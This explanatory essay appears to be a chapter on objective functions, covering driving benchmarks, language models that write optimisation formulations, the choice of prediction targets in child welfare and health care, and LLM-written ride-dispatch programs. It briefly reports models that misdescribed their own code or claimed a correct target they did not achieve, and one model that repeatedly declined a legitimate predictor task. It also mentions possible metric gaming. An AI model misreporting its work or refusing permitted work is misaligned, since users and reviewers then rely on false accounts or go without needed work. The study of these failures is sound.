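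The extended version of the score adds checks such as traffic lights and lane keeping. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that trained human drivers average only about 0.9 on it. They lose points mostly for slow progress and for leaving the centre of the lane, often for a good reason such as giving a parked vehicle more room. The researchers collected 1,166 test pairs of plans from scenes of this kind, and one of the researchers chose the better plan in each pair. The extended score matched that choice in 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers deliberately chose scenes where the score might fail, so it probably does better in ordinary traffic, and a second judge might have chosen differently.

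In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed ambiguous pairs from this set and found 56.5% agreement on the remaining 862. Their own method agreed in 82.8% of them. It uses an AI model to decide which rules are relevant to the scene, then applies only those. If a car has to cross the lane marking to pass roadworks, the lane-keeping rule is left out of the average. To train the model, they had people judge whether human driving that broke a rule was still reasonable, which gave them 33,577 short samples.

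This brings in context that fixed rules leave out, but it may weaken the protection against crashes. In Sun and colleagues' formula, the collision check is one of seven items in a weighted average. With equal weights, a plan that failed only that check would score 6/7, or about 0.86, whereas the older score would give it zero. They tested the method on recorded drives and have not yet used it to train a car.

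Both studies involved researchers at NVIDIA, but a benchmark need not match the objective a company trains its cars on. Outsiders can learn little about the weights from the public measures of commercial systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a Rater Feedback Score, in which experts rate three possible paths for a scene and a program's plan is scored by the closest one. According to Song and colleagues, the ratings have no public guide, so outsiders cannot tell what separates a 7 from an 8. California requires companies to report collisions and how many miles their test cars drive, on average, before the self-driving system switches off or a person takes over. Knox and colleagues note that cautious safety drivers prevent crashes but make the second figure look worse, and that neither figure accounts for how difficult the driving was.

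These reports describe how cars have performed, not how much risk their objectives allow in order to save time. A developer could disclose this without publishing its reward function, by stating the crash rate above which its objective scores leaving the car parked higher than driving, and the largest crash risk it allows for arriving a minute earlier.

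## When a language model writes the objective

The researchers who wrote those driving rewards at least chose the numbers themselves. A manager who needs a delivery plan can now describe it in a paragraph and leave the formula to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, describe how people traditionally divide this work. Someone who knows the business explains the task, specialists in the field interpret it, operations researchers write the mathematics, and programmers turn that into code. A language model can take over everything after the first step. From the written request it produces:

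- the variables, which are the quantities the plan has to settle, such as which van visits which customer
- the objective function
- the constraints
- code that passes all of this to a solver, the program that searches for the best plan

### Three vans

Suppose a company delivers vaccines that have to stay cold. The longer a van is out, the more likely its load is to spoil, so the manager asks for a plan that makes the longest route as short as possible. The company has three vans and two possible plans.

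| Plan | Routes | Total distance | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 and 10 km | 30 km | 10 km |
| B | 4, 4 and 18 km | 26 km | 18 km |

The manager's request calls for plan A. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the lengths of the routes, a correct model adds a variable *z* and reads

minimise *z*, subject to *L*₁ ≤ *z*, *L*₂ ≤ *z* and *L*₃ ≤ *z*

The solver can lower *z* only as far as the longest route, so minimising *z* minimises that route. But delivery problems more commonly minimise total distance, and a language model might write

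minimise *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃

The solver then returns plan B, which saves 4 km of driving in total but sends one van 8 km further. The code runs without errors, every customer gets a delivery, and the solver correctly labels the plan "optimal" because it is the best one for the objective in the code. Li and colleagues' list of errors includes "objective substitution", but its separate entry for replacing an objective about risk or extreme values may fit this case better.

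Researchers usually test such systems on problems with a known answer, comparing the objective value of the returned plan with the correct value. That would expose the mistake here, since the value should be 10 and is 26. But if the test problem had only one van, the longest route and the total would be equal, and the wrong model would pass. A manager with a new problem also has no correct value to compare with.

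Checking preference orderings, as described in the last section, works better. If the manager prefers plan A to plan B but the generated objective gives plan B the better score, the objective is wrong. The manager doesn't need to know about solvers to do this, but does have to think of a pair of plans that the right and wrong objectives would rank differently.

### How often the translation goes wrong

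Li and colleagues sorted the possible errors into 83 types in four classes. They then had 13 language models translate the same 484 problems, and operations research experts checked all 6,292 results. One result can contain errors from several classes. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Class | Types | Example | Results with such an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | Minimises the total instead of the longest route | 92 |
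| Variables | 18 | Allows a plan to use 2.4 vans | 1,126 |
| Constraints | 31 | Turns "exactly two" into "at most two" | 571 |
| Implementation | 16 | Leaves out of the code a limit that is in the mathematics | 675 |

About a third of the results contained an error. Among the 4,788 that produced the correct objective value, 580 (12%) still contained one. In the constraint example, the faulty model gives the right answer as long as the cheapest plan uses two of the items, and fails when prices change so that using only one is cheaper.

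| Language model | Correct value | Fully correct | Wrong despite correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 81.4% | 67.8% | 16.8% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

The last column gives the share of results with the correct value that were nonetheless wrong. SIRL, a small model trained for optimisation with feedback from a solver, matched the correct value more often than any other model but was well behind Kimi on full correctness. This could be another case of Goodhart's law if the training rewarded matching values, but Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

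Li and colleagues left out two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, because the problems were too easy for them and would have produced too few errors to study. Nearly half the problems came from a collection of easy exercises, and only ten from one built around industrial problems. Li and colleagues say the stronger models can still fail on much harder problems, but give no error rates. A company using a leading model can therefore expect few mistakes on textbook exercises, but the error rate on its own planning problems is unknown.

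Only 1.5% of the results had a wrong objective. This is encouraging, but the experts had kept only problems worded clearly enough to model without guessing, so the right objective was always in the text. Boston's planners would have had to include the cost of after-school care in their request for a language model to translate the request into the right objective.

### Checking a model against the request

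Li and colleagues also built a system, OptArgus, that uses several language-model agents to look for these errors. It compares the request, the mathematics and the code as follows:

1. A coordinating agent lists what the request contains, separating firm requirements from preferences, and decides which specialists to call.
2. Up to four specialists look for errors, one each for the objective, variables, constraints and code. For each suspected error, they give its type, the evidence and a score for how well the evidence supports it.
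3. The coordinator asks for a second opinion if one finding depends on another. For example, an objective may look wrong only because a variable has the wrong definition.
4. Fixed rules remove duplicates and errors that merely follow from a more basic one, then rank the rest. If nothing is left, the system reports no error.

Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single agent that did everything in one pass. On the 484 correct reference models, OptArgus reported no errors in 85.3% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the single agent. The researchers also inserted one error into each of 1,266 models. OptArgus identified the right class of error in its first finding in 76.7% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the single agent, and the exact type in 40.3%, compared with 33.9%. For eight of the 18 types of objective error, the researchers could not construct a suitable test case.

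For the 6,292 results from real language models, the researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with every missed error or false alarm. OptArgus scored 0.54 for objective errors, compared with 0.40 for the single agent. A detector that found 50 of the 92 objective errors and raised 43 false alarms would also score about 0.54. When the researchers removed their detailed instructions for each specialist, the score fell to 0.02, so dividing up the work did not produce the benefit by itself.

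False alarms become a bigger problem as the models under review improve. Suppose a strong language model formulates 950 out of 1,000 problems correctly. If OptArgus flagged correct models at the same rate as in the test, it would flag about 140 of the 950. Even if it also caught all 50 faulty models, nearly three in four alarms would be false, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them.

A detector of this kind also treats the request as correct. Under its instructions, the single agent must not change "minimise profit" to "maximise profit" on business intuition alone. That is sensible for checking a translation, but it lets mistakes in the request through. If the manager in the example had carelessly asked for the least total distance, plan B would pass the audit and the vaccines would still travel 18 km.

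### When the request leaves the target open

Many requests state the objective less plainly. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts people's risk in child welfare, health care and employment. In all three areas, past decisions had changed the outcomes in the data.

In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and an investigation can lead to services that help the family. They need to know the risk if nobody investigates. The records show whether someone reported the child again within six months, but many of the children in the records had received help. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 children.

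| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, reported again | 8 | 5 |
| Not investigated | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, reported again | 10 | 20 |
| Recorded rate for the whole group | 18% | 25% |
| Rate without investigation | 50% | 25% |

A model trained on all the records will rank group B as the higher risk, although group A's risk is twice as high without an investigation. Group A's children look safe because the investigations worked, and a worker who relied on the prediction might stop investigating them.

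One solution is to train only on children who were not investigated. Another is to train on all the children, include the past decision as an input, and set it to "not investigated" when making predictions. Both work only if, among children with the same recorded features, those investigated would have had the same risk as the rest without an investigation. If workers investigated because a caller sounded frightened, but didn't record that, the 20 uninvestigated children in group A may have been safer than the other 80.

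Zhang and Coston gave each model seven versions of the prompt and ran each version 30 times for every dataset. For four of these versions, the table shows how often the code estimated the risk or outcome without intervention. The older group is six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group is five tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare: older | Child welfare: newer | Health care: older | Health care: newer | Employment: older | Employment: newer |
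|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| How help affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | 51% | 100% | 57% | 99% | 51% | 99% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68% | 100% | 72% | 99% | 78% | 100% |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Without guidance, even the newer models usually chose the wrong target in two of the three areas. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in seven. The models may have done better on employment because they were familiar with the data, which come from a job-training study that researchers have long used to teach and test this problem.

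For the newer models, a plain description of the situation was enough. They could apparently use the method but did not apply it until the prompt explained how people would use the predictions. A person who already understands the problem can easily supply that description, but someone who has never thought about how past help affects the records would probably leave it out and get code for the wrong target.

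In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, the explanation that came with the code acknowledged the problem, but the code did not solve it. Most of these responses stated explicitly that the predictions were not for children left without help. Someone who ran the code without reading the explanation carefully would miss this. Misleading claims were rarer. In response to the three plain-language versions of the prompt, 8.1% of the older models' responses and 0.15% of the newer models' claimed to estimate the right target when the code did not, or described the code wrongly.

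Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so they could not measure how much the wrong target would have changed the predictions. In the health-care data, fewer than 1% of patients had been in the programme, and the effect on most predictions was probably small. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to mark the responses, although it was also one of the models they tested. One author marked 105 of the newer responses by hand and agreed with Claude's judgement of the code in 104.

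The study also covers only one way to choose the wrong target. The health-care prompt specified cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues had criticised as a stand-in for illness. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that accounting for past decisions does not correct that choice of target.

Neither study tested whether a language model would ask the user about an objective that the request leaves out. Li and colleagues removed ambiguous problems, and Zhang and Coston scored code and explanations but not questions. Some responses raised ethical concerns. The older models declined to build the child-welfare predictor 44 times, and 43 of those refusals came from one OpenAI model.

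A question could matter because people tend to accept what the software suggests. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic, in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices about method and 92% of choices about which outcome to measure.

### Running a program with and without its objective

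Reading the formula may not be enough if a language model has also written the program that is supposed to follow it. In *RideSkill*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write programs for a ride service in which passengers share vehicles, and tested them in a simulation based on real trips in Manhattan. The language model first writes simple dispatch rules, such as sending the nearest car. It then writes a program that sets how much each rule counts for each car, given the platform's chosen objective.

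For every simple rule, the language model also invents an aim and writes a formula to score it. Units can distort such a formula, as with the couriers' assignment score. One measure it can use, the passenger-minutes of travel assigned to cars, typically lies between 36,000 and 107,000 for an hour of demand. Another, the share of orders assigned, lies between 0.20 and 0.98. If a formula adds the two, the share of orders can change the total by less than one point. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to put typical values into the formula and check which outcomes score highest.

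After the search for a good rule, the language model compares the rule's measured behaviour with the original aim. If the formula rewarded the wrong behaviour, the system rewrites the formula and searches again. If the rule does something coherent but different from its description, the system keeps the rule and corrects the description. Correcting the description is reasonable for building a varied collection of rules, but in a school district or a hospital it would mean changing the stated aim to fit whatever the algorithm had done.

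The program that combines the rules works out the objective's weights by scoring pairs of invented events that differ in one respect, rather than by reading the platform's objective as text. If a trip with a two-minute pickup scores 10 and the same trip with a five-minute pickup scores 7, each extra minute of pickup time lowers the score by one point. An auditor could use this method on any objective that a company lets outsiders query, without seeing the formula. The method reveals weights only for the attributes that somebody thinks to vary, and a single pair could miss a penalty that begins at ten minutes.

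But a program can contain code that reads the objective and still ignore the result. Zhao and colleagues test for this with paired runs. They simulate the same hour of demand twice with the same random numbers, once giving the program the objective and once withholding it. Since nothing else differs, any change in behaviour comes from the objective. The language model examines the results and picks one of four verdicts:

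- the behaviour changed in ways that follow from the objective
- it changed in ways that do not
- it did not change
- the results were mixed

The system records the verdict for a person to review and does not use it to change the program. Zhao and colleagues also publish averages from five test periods, with times in minutes.

| Objective given to the program | Wait for pickup | Time in the car | Detour (part of time in the car) | Orders completed |
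|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 5.33 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Short pickup times | 1.39 | 5.27 | 0.15 | 82% |
| Small detours | 1.80 | 5.10 | 0.17 | 81% |
| Priority for long trips (described in words) | 3.37 | 7.07 | 1.75 | 72% |

The program clearly responds to its objective. The first two objectives improved the measures they were meant to improve, although asking for small detours made waits slightly longer. The third had the largest effect, but it is much less clear that the program did what the platform wanted. Passengers spent 1.74 minutes longer in the car, but 1.45 of those minutes were extra detour. Excluding detours, the average completed trip grew by only 0.29 minutes, or about 17 seconds. Waits doubled, and fewer passengers reached their destination before the simulation ended.

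Zhao and colleagues regard the longer detours as an unavoidable result of favouring long trips when most orders along the way are short. The averages may also miss some long trips still under way at the end. Even so, someone who looked only at time in the car would conclude that the program had found much longer trips, when most of the increase came from driving passengers out of their way. The comparison also omits the score under each objective, so it does not show whether the program did better by the platform's own formula.

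A paired run that shows no change is also ambiguous, because the program may be ignoring the objective, or its default behaviour may already be what the objective rewards. Changing one weight in steps gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the weight on detours shortened detours, and raising the weight on pickup time shortened waits. A program that ignored its objective would produce this pattern only by chance.

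None of these runs can show that the objective itself is right. If it has no term for crashes or for drivers' rest, a program can follow it perfectly and pass the test. Whoever reviews the verdict therefore has to compare the objective with what passengers, drivers and other road users care about, which the simulation does not measure.

The manager could easily apply the paired test to the three vans by running the generated program twice on the problem where plans A and B are the only choices, first to minimise the longest route and then to minimise total distance. A program that uses the objective it is given should return A the first time and B the second. If it returns B both times, it is minimising distance whatever the manager asks for.
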